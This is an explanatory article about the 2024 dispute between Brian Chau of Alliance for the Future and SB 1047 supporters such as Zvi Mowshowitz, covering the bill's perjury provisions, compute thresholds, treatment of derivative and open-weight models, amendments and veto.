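# Replies to Brian Chau from AI safety writers, including Zvi Mowshowitz

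## Who is Brian Chau, and who answered him?

Brian Chau is a newsletter writer and former machine learning engineer. In 2024 he directed Alliance for the Future (AFTF), a Washington nonprofit founded that March to oppose AI regulation. As its director, he campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety duties for developers of the largest AI models. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Supporters of the bill answered many of Chau's claims while it was still before the legislature. The most persistent was Zvi Mowshowitz, another newsletter writer, who replied to Chau by name in May 2024. The two disagreed over whether the bill would have jailed developers for paperwork mistakes and whether its rules would have applied to start-ups and openly released models. Chau also objected to the bill's backers, some of whom receive money from donors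 in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers.

### Chau and Alliance for the Future

Chau comes from pure mathematics, and Alliance for the Future's *About Us* also credits him with international computer science awards. By early 2024 he was writing a newsletter and hosting a podcast, both called From the New World. According to the notes to an interview from that period, CSPI's *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau*, he was not worried about the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. He thought that many people who write about the dangers of AI rely on flawed analogies and know little about the technology. He worried instead that regulation would halt AI, as he believed it had halted nuclear power.

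AFTF is a 501(c)(4), a kind of American nonprofit that can lobby. Perry Metzger, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, chairs the board. Its other members are Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America, and Guillaume Verdon, who runs the AI hardware company Extropic. Verdon also founded effective accelerationism, a movement whose followers want technology to advance as fast as possible, and posted about it under the name Based Beff Jezos. Chau kept some distance from the movement, telling an interviewer shortly after AFTF's launch that effective accelerationists have views on the meaning of life, whereas he and AFTF were concerned with practical policy.

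Alliance for the Future (AFTF) set out its aims in a manifesto, which Chau published in his newsletter. Its central argument was that AI is a process, a set of statistical methods, and that licensing it would be like licensing statistics. AFTF therefore wanted the law to punish harmful acts and leave the tools alone, just as courts punish someone who commits fraud with a program written in C++ and not the inventors of the language. It also wanted "regulation with a scalpel, not a hammer," and opposed new agencies and licensing schemes, which it saw as tools of regulatory capture, where established firms use rules to shut out newer rivals.

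SB 1047 went against this philosophy by placing duties on developers before anyone had misused their models and by creating a new state office. However, Chau's opposition was not quite unconditional. In the same interview, he said he weighed costs and benefits. He thought it was not worth harming the great majority of innocent users to catch a few bad actors, but he would support, or at least not oppose, a law that went after the bad actors with negligible burden on everyone else. He made no such allowance for restrictions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. He would strongly oppose anything that prevented their publication. Whether SB 1047 met his cost-benefit standard depends largely on how many developers it would have burdened and how heavily, much of which can be checked against the bill's text.

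### How the bill worked in the spring of 2024

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Models Act* (Wiener, Roth and Stern, 2024) on 7 February 2024, with senators Roth and Stern as coauthors. They amended the bill on 20 March, and further changes followed. Under the version Chau and Mowshowitz argued over, a developer planning a new model would have worked through four questions.

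1. Is the model covered? The analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee gives the main test: a covered model is one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training measures how much computing went into a model. A second test, the similar-performance clause, took in any model that a developer could reasonably expect to match what 10^26 FLOP would have achieved in 2024, as measured by the usual benchmarks. A developer whose model met neither test owed the state nothing, not even a form.

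2. Is the model derivative? A derivative model was a copy of an existing model, modified or not, or a combination of one with other software. Someone who adapted Meta's Llama, for example, had no duties under the bill. Any duties fell on Meta, as the original developer. The definition put no limit on how much further training a derivative model could receive, a gap that Chau pointed out and Mowshowitz conceded.

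3. Does the model qualify for a limited duty exemption? This was an optional certification that lifted most of the duties. A developer could claim it by giving "reasonable assurance" that the model, and anything derived from it, would lack hazardous capabilities. The other route was to show that the model would be no more capable than one already known to be safe or already exempt.

4. If no exemption applies, what does the developer owe? During training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and keep a written safety protocol with tests for hazardous capabilities. Releasing the model required reasonable safeguards against the use of any such capabilities. After that came periodic reviews, an annual report, and a report within 72 hours of any safety incident.

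"Hazardous capability" was defined narrowly, as the ability to enable certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. These were the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and at least $500 million of damage from an AI system autonomously doing what would be a crime for a human. A final clause added other threats of comparable severity. Critics feared that this clause would cover ordinary harms that added up to $500 million, such as many small email frauds. Mowshowitz thought this was a misreading, because it would make the specific conditions in the other clauses pointless, but he still wanted clearer wording.

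Developers certified the exemption themselves, before or after training, and did not have to wait for approval. Some critics misunderstood this and believed that nobody could train a model without an exemption, and even Mowshowitz wrote in one article that developers could "apply" for it. A developer who was wrong in good faith had 30 days to report the error and stop operating the model until it complied with the ordinary duties. A deliberate lie was perjury, and people also disputed how far that provision reached.

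The new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance, received certifications and published incident reports. The state Attorney General would have handled enforcement and could have sued for civil penalties. The bill also would have required operators of large computing clusters to verify the identity of customers able to train a covered model. It proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others. The idea came from the progressive nonprofit Economic Security Project Action, according to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account by a supporter of the bill.

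Whether developers could give the "reasonable assurance" the bill required was a harder question than whether its paperwork was heavy. The term comes from auditing, where it means high confidence but not proof. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor doubted that any developer could give this assurance in good faith, since nobody knew how to stop users from bypassing a model's safeguards with prompts. Mowshowitz replied in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation* that he could give it immediately for every publicly available model, including GPT-4, because none was capable enough to be hazardous. This answers Taylor only for the models of that time. Mowshowitz accepted that the assurance might become impossible for some stronger model, and that the law would then limit how capable a model developers could release. He considered this a reason to have the law, but for someone with Chau's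 commitment to open-weight models it was a reason to oppose it, and reading the bill more closely would not have resolved that disagreement.

### Mowshowitz's replies

Mowshowitz writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, much of which covers AI and AI policy. He had already defended SB 1047 against Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, when many more objections to the bill spread across Twitter and Substack in late April. Chau objected in a thread that called it "the most brazen attempt to hurt startups and open source yet". Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047* later quotes that line in a long list of criticisms of the bill.

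Mowshowitz responded on 2 May with a post of about thirty questions and answers, for which he had collected every objection he could find. Only a small part of it concerns Chau. Mowshowitz gives far more attention to Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.ai, and includes many other critics. He first mentions Chau when discussing the similar-performance clause, where he calls Chau's reading confused but still suggests clearer wording. He returns to Chau under a heading taken from the "brazen attempt" line. There he rejects the claims that the bill singled out models able to compete with OpenAI and that it made paperwork mistakes a felony, then credits Chau with an important point about derivative models.

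Mowshowitz discusses two members of AFTF's board in the same post. Metzger had predicted that California's AI industry would shut down if the bill passed, and Mowshowitz offered to bet against that prediction. Askonas had raised the problem with derivative models, and Mowshowitz cited him in support of an amendment.

In the same post, Mowshowitz also disputed the principle behind AFTF's manifesto, that lawmakers should regulate the use of AI and leave development alone. He was replying to Howard, who had urged the same approach. Mowshowitz considered it unworkable for the most dangerous capabilities. Once a developer has put a model with such capabilities on the internet, he argued, the state can only punish people after a catastrophe or watch everyone closely enough to prevent one. The manifesto's example of C++ does not answer this argument, because it assumes that the harm is small enough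 to remedy adequately by punishing people afterwards.

Later in May, the magazine *Asterisk* published a condensed version of the post. In it, Mowshowitz named both Chau and AFTF and took a sharper tone. He quoted AFTF's claim, in a call to action, that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers", and called this and similar statements "to put it mildly — false." The division could not make arrests, enforce the rules or block a release.

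One of his attributions is doubtful. The article credits Chau with an impact analysis warning that the bill concentrates power, "even military power", in the division. Those words appear on Context Fund's page, which names no author and quotes Chau only as one critic among many. The page now includes material from August 2024, so an earlier version may have named an author. Without a named author, the AFTF call to action is safer evidence of what Chau's side was telling the public.

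### Others who answered

The only other known direct exchange is an episode of the Upstream podcast, *Brian Chau on Spreading Informed AI Optimism* (2024), in which Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, talked with Chau about his work in Washington. It came out on 26 April, before Mowshowitz's post, and was more a discussion than a rebuttal. No other supporter of the bill seems to have published a reply to Chau by name. When Mowshowitz reviewed reactions to the first big round of amendments in June, he discussed Ball, the economist Samuel Hammond and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, but not Chau.

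Several supporters of SB 1047 answered the same claims without singling anyone out. In *In Support of SB 1047*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, wrote that opponents were running a "full scare campaign" against a mild bill. He could make sense of the opposition only as fear that once lawmakers accept that worries about AI catastrophe deserve a hearing, far harsher rules will follow. AFTF's manifesto contains a similar warning, that a crackdown is hard to undo once it has begun. Aaronson objected that the same reasoning would rule out any AI regulation at all, which would conflict with Chau's statement that he could accept a narrow law.

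The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also addressed what it called "misconception" about the bill, and said the bill's requirements "are not onerous." But its analysis describes an amended version, limited to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, so it is weak evidence of whether Chau was right about the text he attacked in April.

### From the campaign to the veto

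Chau continued to write against the bill after Mowshowitz's replies, first in the *Reason* magazine article *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, and then in a long newsletter essay in June that urged California to block it. The essay does not mention Mowshowitz, but it addresses the main defence of the bill, that its threshold spared small firms, and quotes an open letter in which Wiener made that argument. By then AFTF was part of a large opposition. The Chamber of Progress lists it alongside the venture capital firm a16z and several trade associations in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.

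| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| March | AFTF launches, with Chau as executive director |
| Late April | Chau attacks the bill in a thread on X |
| 2 May | Mowshowitz publishes his questions and answers |
| May | *Asterisk* publishes the condensed version |
| 21 May | The state Senate passes the bill, 32 to 1 |
| June | First major amendments in the Assembly; Chau publishes his essay |
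| August | Further amendments; the Assembly passes the bill, 48 to 16 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill |

Chau has since left AFTF, whose website lists him among its alumni as a former executive director but gives no date or reason for his departure. In 2025, Congress fought over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Metzger, the chairman, signed AFTF's *Alliance for the Future Urges Inclusion of AI Preemption in Reconciliation Bill*, which asked the Senate to keep such a provision in a large budget package. The Senate took it out, and AFTF's *After Reconciliation* called the removal a "serious loss for American innovation."

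The group has continued in that direction. In October 2025 Alliance for the Future (2025) asked the White House science office for a single federal rulebook on AI and faster permits for data centers. It has also joined a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity that is asking Congress to temporarily override certain state laws, as Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* explains. Wiener had told Mowshowitz in 2024 that he would support a good federal law replacing his own.

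## Would SB 1047 have jailed developers for paperwork mistakes?

In his April thread, Chau wrote that SB 1047 would make it "a felony to make a paperwork mistake" for the Frontier Model Division, and that this would allow "selective weaponization and harassment." The felony claim is wrong, because the bill would have made it a crime to lie on certain forms but not to make an honest mistake on them. The worry about selective prosecution is harder to dismiss, because it depends on how prosecutors would have used the law as well as on its wording.

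### Where the felony claim came from

The bill did contain a threat of prison. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its 16 April version, required developers to certify several things under penalty of perjury, a felony in California that carries up to four years in prison. A developer claiming a limited duty exemption before training had to certify its reasons. One claiming the exemption after training also had to submit its test methods and results. A developer of a covered model with no exemption had to certify every year that it was complying with the bill, in a document signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

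Other critics had noticed this before Chau. In early April CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected to "excessively harsh penalties, including potentially criminal liability". Chau returned to the subject in his June essay, writing that the bill would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used." The perjury provisions were still in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) of 5 June, so he was criticizing current text.

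The essay cites the Senate Appropriations Committee's estimate that the bill's expansion of felony perjury could cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars to counties for increased incarceration costs". This is Chau's best evidence, because it comes from the legislature rather than an opponent of the bill. It suggests that the committee thought some people might go to jail for perjury, but it doesn't show whether a mistake counts as perjury.

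### What perjury requires

Mowshowitz's main answer was that perjury means lying. He linked to California's statute and noted that the same penalty applies to false statements on tax returns, benefit forms and many other government documents. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made the same argument to critics in general in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*. He wrote that he certifies medical leave forms under penalty of perjury and does not go to jail if his diagnosis is wrong.

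They were right about the law. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a review of false claims about SB 1047, explains that to be guilty, a defendant must have willfully stated as true something they knew was false. But under section 125 of California's Penal Code, stating something without qualification when you do not know whether it is true is equivalent to stating a known falsehood. An executive might therefore have risked prosecution by certifying test results without looking at them, but not by studying them and honestly drawing the wrong conclusion.

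Andrew Ng raised a different problem in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. The bill required protections "appropriate" to a model's risks, and even leading researchers disagree about what those risks are. Ng asked how developers could then declare under penalty of perjury that they had complied. But vague duties make perjury harder to prove, since a prosecutor would have to show that the developer knew it was falling short of a standard that experts could not agree on. Still, the bill could have caused problems even if nobody went to prison, because a cautious executive might have refused to sign the declaration or delayed a release until the lawyers were comfortable.

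Mowshowitz's argument was weaker when he called good faith "a complete defense" against the Attorney General's civil suits. The bill's good-faith clause covered only errors about the limited duty exemption, and its 30-day deadline ran from the end of training, so a developer that noticed its mistake six months later was too late. No similar clause covered the annual certification.

This gap exposed developers to fines, not prison. A court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. A developer that spent $100 million on a model and honestly but unreasonably claimed an exemption could have owed $10 million. California lawmakers were more lenient in 2025 with SB 53, a successor bill. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they amended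 its ban on false statements to exempt those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

Mowshowitz also argued that prosecutors almost never bring perjury charges. He put federal perjury prosecutions at 300 to 400 a year, out of more than 80,000 criminal cases. He counted nine convictions in California in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined, none of them in the Northern District, which includes San Francisco.

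These figures have limited relevance because a false certification under SB 1047 would have been a crime under state law. The national figure counts only federal prosecutions, and the California figure appears to count only federal convictions, since the Northern District is a federal court district. Neither shows how often California's own prosecutors charge perjury. Brookings also describes charges as rare and convictions as rarer still, because intent is hard to prove, but it gives no numbers. Mowshowitz's conclusion is plausible, but the definition of perjury supports his answer to Chau much better than these statistics do.

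### What the Frontier Model Division could do

Chau's June essay also warned that the Frontier Model Division's "unelected bureaucrats" would have "broad powers to direct criminal liability and change regulatory standards at will." This was milder than AFTF's earlier talk of "police powers", which Mowshowitz had already rejected in *Asterisk*. In his longer post, Mowshowitz had described the Division as an office for guidance and paperwork, and developers would not have needed its approval for anything, by his account.

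Chau was wrong about criminal liability. The Division could have advised the Attorney General about possible violations, but the bill only let the Attorney General bring civil suits over them. Ordinary prosecutors would have decided whether to charge anyone with perjury, and California elects both its Attorney General and its county district attorneys. The Division would also have drafted model jury instructions for cases about violations of the bill's safety duties. This would have given it some influence over how juries judged developers, but the state's Judicial Council could have declined to adopt the instructions.

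Chau had a better case on regulatory standards. Guidance was binding on developers without an exemption, who had to "implement all covered guidance," including the Division's. The Division could also set further criteria for their safety protocols. "At will" is an exaggeration, because the guidance had to be necessary to prevent unreasonable risks from models with hazardous capabilities. But that requirement left a lot of room for judgment, and Mowshowitz conceded that Chau had a "good objection" in saying the guidance was open-ended and could change.

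Mowshowitz also denied that the bill created a new regulatory agency, since the Division would have sat inside the existing Department of Technology. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the Division as "a state entity to oversee the development of these models." Most people would call such a body a regulator, so his answer is rather technical, but the Division would not have been a licensing body.

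### Was Chau misrepresenting the bill?

Responding to the felony claim, Mowshowitz wrote that if Chau did not know what perjury meant, it was because he was "willfully ignorant of this and is saying it anyway." He added that the "several prominent others" who had linked to Chau's thread all "should know better," and told them, "You need to do better."

The bill's text shows that Chau's claim was false, but not whether he believed it. He may have picked it up from other critics, some of them careful. Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz had answered at length, had already written that developers who were wrong about their model's safety risked four years in jail. But Chau made much the same claim in June, a month after Mowshowitz had publicly corrected it. That was careless at best. It would be evidence of bad faith only if Chau had read and understood the correction, and there is no sign either way.

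The Brookings review, published two days before Newsom's veto, lists the perjury claim among four significant misrepresentations of the bill. It names opponents including the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the Chamber of Progress, but not Chau or AFTF. Y Combinator had promoted the idea that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software," which is almost the same as what Chau wrote in June. In response, Brookings quotes Wiener as saying, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury."

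The review also quotes, without naming the source, a claim that the Division would have "police powers" to jail developers for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". "Police powers" matches AFTF's call to action, so AFTF may well be the source. Brookings therefore supports Mowshowitz on the law and shows that the error was common among the bill's opponents, but it offers no independent evidence about Chau's honesty.

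### Should readers assume the harshest enforcement?

Ball offered the best defense of people who read the bill as Chau did. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, written about the original February text, he argued that he had to assume the state would, or at least could, enforce a law more or less to the letter. He saw no other practical way to analyze legislation, particularly on a new subject with little case law. He therefore warned that a developer who wrongly certified a model as safe would be committing a felony.

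Ball's method of reading a law to the letter does not lead to that conclusion, because the legal meaning of "perjury" excludes honest error. Ball came close to saying so himself when he wondered how an uncertain claim about the future could be "knowingly false testimony." He thought the provision might not stand, but he still chose to read the bill as he believed it was written.

Ball's argument about discretion is much stronger. Mowshowitz had said that if the state strictly enforced every law as written, everyone would be in jail within a week. Ball replied that if officials choose when to enforce a law, what matters is "whose discretion is decisive." AI was becoming a political issue, and in his view government agencies had spent two decades stretching existing laws to gain power. Going to court to establish what a law means can also bankrupt a young company, even if it wins. The Reason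 Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance* makes a similar point about perjury, warning that officials might decide arbitrarily which of a developer's mistakes were honest.

Mowshowitz discussed this style of reading in his May post, though not in reply to Ball. He complained that many critics interpret a new law by imagining that their enemies will enforce it in bad faith and that the courts will not stop them. He considered this an excellent exercise for finding loopholes and opportunities for abuse. He also accepted that regulation always brings some regulatory capture, "but not a fully maximal amount."

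This is reasonable as a general approach, but it does not fully answer the worry about selective prosecution. If perjury charges are rare because prosecutors seldom bother, that rarity does little to protect a company that a prosecutor particularly dislikes. Mowshowitz remarked that for a case to go ahead, the prosecutor "needs to be really pissed off," and Brookings acknowledges warnings about an "ambitious prosecutor." The better reply is that SB 1047 would have added little to prosecutors' existing power. Companies sign many government documents under penalty of perjury, and a hostile prosecutor could already look for lies in those. To win a conviction, the prosecutor would still have to prove to a jury that someone lied. But an investigation could be expensive and frightening well before that point, so Chau's warning about harassment had some basis.

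### What changed in August 2024

Legislators removed the criminal penalties in August. Brookings reports that they replaced the perjury provision with California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. It doubts that the change made much practical difference, because courts rarely convict anyone of perjury. *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a press release saying that there were "now no criminal penalties in the bill" and that opponents had "misrepresented this provision".

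Chau does not seem to have replied to Mowshowitz directly, but he did respond to the amendments. He wrote in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that the bill had "genuinely improved", most notably on criminal liability. He said it would now fine researchers for publishing open source models "instead of arresting" them, which Wiener had "initially denied the bill was doing." Wiener's denial was correct, because no version of the bill made it a crime to publish a model. The amendments removed a penalty for lying, but that does not show that the penalty had ever applied to anything else.

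Under another change, the Attorney General could seek fines only after a model had caused critical harm or when such harm was imminent. The AI developer Anthropic had asked for this change, and Brookings considered it the most significant amendment and a substantial weakening of the bill. In his article, Chau says only that the fines would "bankrupt any individual or small company".

Chau also disputed supporters' claim that the amendments had eliminated the Frontier Model Division. He wrote that it was gone "in name only" because a Board of Frontier Models had replaced it. He was partly right, since the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later described the board as "a new state agency" that would oversee the development of frontier models. But the amendments changed more than the name. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the nine-member board could issue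 regulations on audits and adjust the computing thresholds, but developers no longer had to follow its guidance on preventing risks. Most of the reports they would have sent to the Division now went to the Attorney General.

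## Would the compute threshold have reached startups and open models?

SB 1047 would have applied to almost nobody in the spring of 2024, and Chau was mostly concerned with its later effects. He argued that cheaper computing would push more companies over the compute threshold every year. He also thought the similar-performance clause would cover efficient start-ups that stayed below the threshold, and the derivative-model definition would make open-weight developers liable for other people's misuse. He was largely right about how far the spring text could eventually reach, though amendments that summer removed most of the problem. He was wrong that the bill singled out OpenAI's competitors, and his main example of unfair liability was weak.

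### The moving threshold

In his June essay, Chau called the threshold "a moving target that will affect more companies every year." The number stayed at 10^26 FLOP, but the industry was growing towards it. If trends continued, he wrote, the bill would probably apply to at least one model released in the next year and to "a wide range of models in roughly four years." A major reason was the falling cost of computing, which lets a developer train a larger model each year on the same budget.

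Mowshowitz never replied to the essay, but he had discussed the threshold in May when answering critics in general. It was higher than the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini models, and he thought the bill "probably covers zero currently available models." The only open-weight model that might reach it was the largest version of Llama 3, which Meta was still training. He didn't expect the rules to apply to small developers for years. After that, he thought, anyone who built a GPT-5-level model from scratch "can owe us some reports." Scott Alexander made a similar argument in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, estimating that safety tests would add less than 1 percent to the cost of a model at that level.

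Alexander's estimate is based on a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but Chau argued that the cost would fall. As a rough calculation, if a chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and a training run achieves 40 percent of that, then 10^26 FLOP takes 250 billion chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million. If the price of computing halves twice, the same run costs about $35 million.

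The spring text would have covered both runs. But on 5 June, the same day as Chau's essay, the California Legislature amended the bill so that a covered model also had to use more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. The cheaper run would no longer have been covered.

| | At $2 per chip-hour | At $0.50 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | $35 million |
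| Covered by the spring text? | Yes | Yes |
| Covered after 5 June? | Yes | No |
| Training compute needed for coverage after 5 June | 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP |

The final bill would have let a state agency change the FLOP figure starting in 2027. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), there would "always be a $100 million monetary threshold," adjusted for inflation. Mowshowitz noted in August that 10^26 FLOP would almost certainly cost less than $100 million by 2027. The agency could therefore have raised the effective threshold, but lowering the FLOP figure would not have brought any new developers under the bill.

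This floor answers most of Chau's first argument, but Mowshowitz did not propose it and disliked it. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024), he called the change "The Big Flip" and blamed it on industry lobbyists and "hyperbolic false claims." His objection makes sense if the aim is to regulate dangerous capabilities, because a model does not become safer when the chips that trained it get cheaper. By August he had come to support the overall compromise, calling it the "best light-touch bill we are ever going to get."

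He also did not want thresholds to be as low as possible. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a much stricter model bill for Congress. It would have required developers using at least 10^24 FLOP to register their training plans and test their models every month. At the $2 price above, that much computing costs about $1.4 million. Mowshowitz reviewed the bill in *RTFB*, short for "read the bill", and generally admired it, but he thought this threshold should have been higher. He responds there to several of the bill's critics, including Will Duffield of the Cato Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, but does not mention Chau or AFTF.

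### Would the bill have caught efficient start-ups?

The similar-performance clause covered models that performed about as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have in 2024. In April, Chau wrote that the bill's backers "literally specify that they want to regulate models capable of competing with OpenAI." In his June essay, he argued more carefully that start-ups could build efficient models to compete with the leaders, stay under the compute limit, and still face the same rules.

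Mowshowitz called the April claim "ludicrous hyperbole". He gave his full reasons in reply to Chilson, who had argued that the clause existed to stop smaller rivals from having lower compliance costs. Mowshowitz answered that the bill targeted capability, that 10^26 FLOP was only the best available way to estimate it, and that a developer who reached the same capability with less compute would have created the same danger.

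This is a good account of the clause's purpose, and the text doesn't mention OpenAI or competition. But a rule can hurt competitors without being designed to. Mowshowitz accepted that regulation can protect large firms, but replied that compliance would cost little compared with training. That reply is weakest for the companies Chau had in mind, because an efficient start-up spends much less on training and may face similar legal bills.

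The two also read the clause's test differently. Chau thought that strong performance on "any of multiple unspecified benchmarks" would be enough. Mowshowitz agreed that such a rule would be too broad, but he read the clause as requiring an overall judgment. The text referred to benchmarks of "general performance", which supports his reading, though Chau was right that it did not specify them.

Mowshowitz's first concession was that the clause's wording was "technically ambiguous if you are being sufficiently dense." It could refer to the performance that a competent 10^26 FLOP training run should achieve, or to the performance of any actual model trained with that much compute. On the second reading, one badly trained model could lower the threshold for everyone. Mowshowitz thought the first reading was obviously right and called Chau's interpretation "at best confused," but he suggested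 clearer language and a specific date in 2024.

The clause's use of 2024 as a fixed reference year was a bigger problem than its ambiguity. The performance threshold would stay at the 2024 level, while improved training methods would let developers reach it with less computing each year.

How quickly this would have mattered depends on how fast the training compute for a fixed capability falls. Longterm Wiki, citing the research group Epoch AI, says algorithmic efficiency doubles every 6 to 12 months. That figure is secondhand, so the following estimate is rough. After three years, matching a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 would take between one-eighth and one-sixty-fourth as much computing. If the price of computing had also halved twice, the cost would fall from $139 million to between $500,000 and $4.3 million, which many start-ups could afford.

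Mowshowitz wrote that by 2027 small models might perform at the level of GPT-5, and the law might start applying to many more companies. He expected most models behind the frontier to qualify for limited duty exemptions, which would make the requirements "trivial". If developers could not honestly claim exemptions for models at that level, he thought the rules should apply, because training models cheaply "does not change what they can do."

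The exemption would have helped, but to qualify by comparison, a model had to score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that was already exempt or plainly harmless. A startup whose model beat the older one on a single benchmark would have needed its own safety case. Even a company that qualified had to follow the official guidance and certify its reasoning under penalty of perjury. For most companies, the burden would have been much less than the "mountain of compliance" Chau described, but more than the "zero or minimal impact" Mowshowitz predicted for most of California's AI industry.

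The 5 June amendments removed the every-benchmark condition and the similar-performance clause itself. After that, a start-up that trained an efficient model with less than 10^26 FLOP had no duties under the bill. The campaign site's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* later said that the vast majority of AI start-ups "would have little or no new duties". This was a fair description of the amended bill, though it would have been a risky promise about the version Chau attacked in April.

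### Who answers for a modified open-weight model?

Mowshowitz's second concession was about a gap Chau had pointed out in April, that a derivative model could receive unlimited further training. Mowshowitz imagined a company, Acme, that trains the largest Llama 3 model with another 10^27 FLOP, bringing it up to the level of GPT-5. Under the spring text, Meta would have been responsible for the result and Acme would have had no obligations.

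This was unfair to Meta and gave Acme an easy way to avoid the law. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, observed that someone could do the same to any open model, however harmless. Another critic argued that even publishing untrained weights might be risky. Mowshowitz doubted that courts would accept such absurd results but saw no reason to take the chance.

His solution was to cap added training. Once a second developer had used more than 25 percent of the original training compute, or more than 10^26 FLOP if that was lower, the model would no longer count as derivative and the second developer would take over the duties. The June amendments adopted the 25 percent limit but not the 10^26 FLOP one. Mowshowitz welcomed this as "The Big Fix", but he wanted the text to make clear that "fine tuning" included large-scale further training.

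Leaving out the second limit created a new gap for very large models. If the original developer had used 10^27 FLOP to train a model, someone else could have trained it further with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the threshold for a new model, without becoming responsible for the result. A later version closed the gap with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

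In August the legislature added a dollar limit. Under the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a company that fine-tuned a covered model became its developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million on computing. At the prices assumed above, that much training costs about $42 million, or $10.4 million after prices halve twice. No agency could change the $10 million figure, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. A company also had to reach both limits through its own training, so earlier fine-tuning by others did not count.

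These rules protected most people who modified open models, but the original developer still had to consider what others could make a model do with small, cheap changes. Nick Moran compared this to banning the sale of blank books because buyers might write something dangerous in them. Mowshowitz replied that if a little fine-tuning is enough to make a model help with chemical weapons, the original developer has done most of the work of giving it that ability. The analogy would hold only if modifying the model cost about as much as training it.

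Chau also thought that start-ups that do not train their own models would find far fewer open models to modify. This was possible, and Mowshowitz listed a similar concern among SB 1047's real downsides: any eventual limit on capability might restrict open models more than closed ones. He wrote that under the Center for AI Policy's much stricter bill, open-weight models in the "high-concern" category "must be illegal, period" if the bill's standards were to be taken seriously. SB 1047 contained no such ban, and developers could have released any open model for which they could give reasonable assurance.

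Some critics thought SB 1047 made open models impossible because it required developers to be able to shut their models down. Mowshowitz pointed out that this requirement covered only copies in a developer's possession. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that the June amendments made this clearer by excluding models released under standard open licenses.

### The email and the malware

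Chau illustrated the danger to open developers with an example in which an AI model writes a simple introductory email and a criminal adds a link to malware. Chau argued that the developer "could still be held liable" for the crime because the bill counted a model combined with other software as a derivative model.

Pope had raised almost the same example in April, and Mowshowitz had answered him in May. On his reading, ordinary email scams did not count as a covered harm, however much damage they did in total. The harm also had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model, and criminals can write a short email themselves. Finally, the developer had to have broken one of the bill's rules, so somebody misusing its model was not enough to make it liable.

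Chau's example does expose a weakness in the spring text, which compared what a criminal could do with a covered model to what the criminal could do without one. If covered models later became ordinary office tools, a court might have decided that they made an attack easier simply by being useful in general. Mowshowitz saw this problem and proposed comparing a model with other covered models known to be safe. The June text made a similar change. Its test was whether the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a model that did not qualify for an exemption.

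The final bill addressed Chau's scenario almost exactly. It excluded harms from a covered model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to cause them. The exclusion would normally cover an email that only linked to malware, but it might not apply if the model helped write the malware.

### How the forecasts turned out

Chau's one-year forecast was correct. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, eight months after his essay, as the first model in its database estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk had founded xAI only in 2023, but it had raised billions of dollars and was hardly the kind of start-up that critics of the bill wanted to protect.

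Chau's four-year forecast runs until mid-2028. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 10 models above the threshold by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its lower scenario and 80 in its higher one), and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If growth is near the middle of this range, Chau's forecast of a "wide range of models" will also be accurate.

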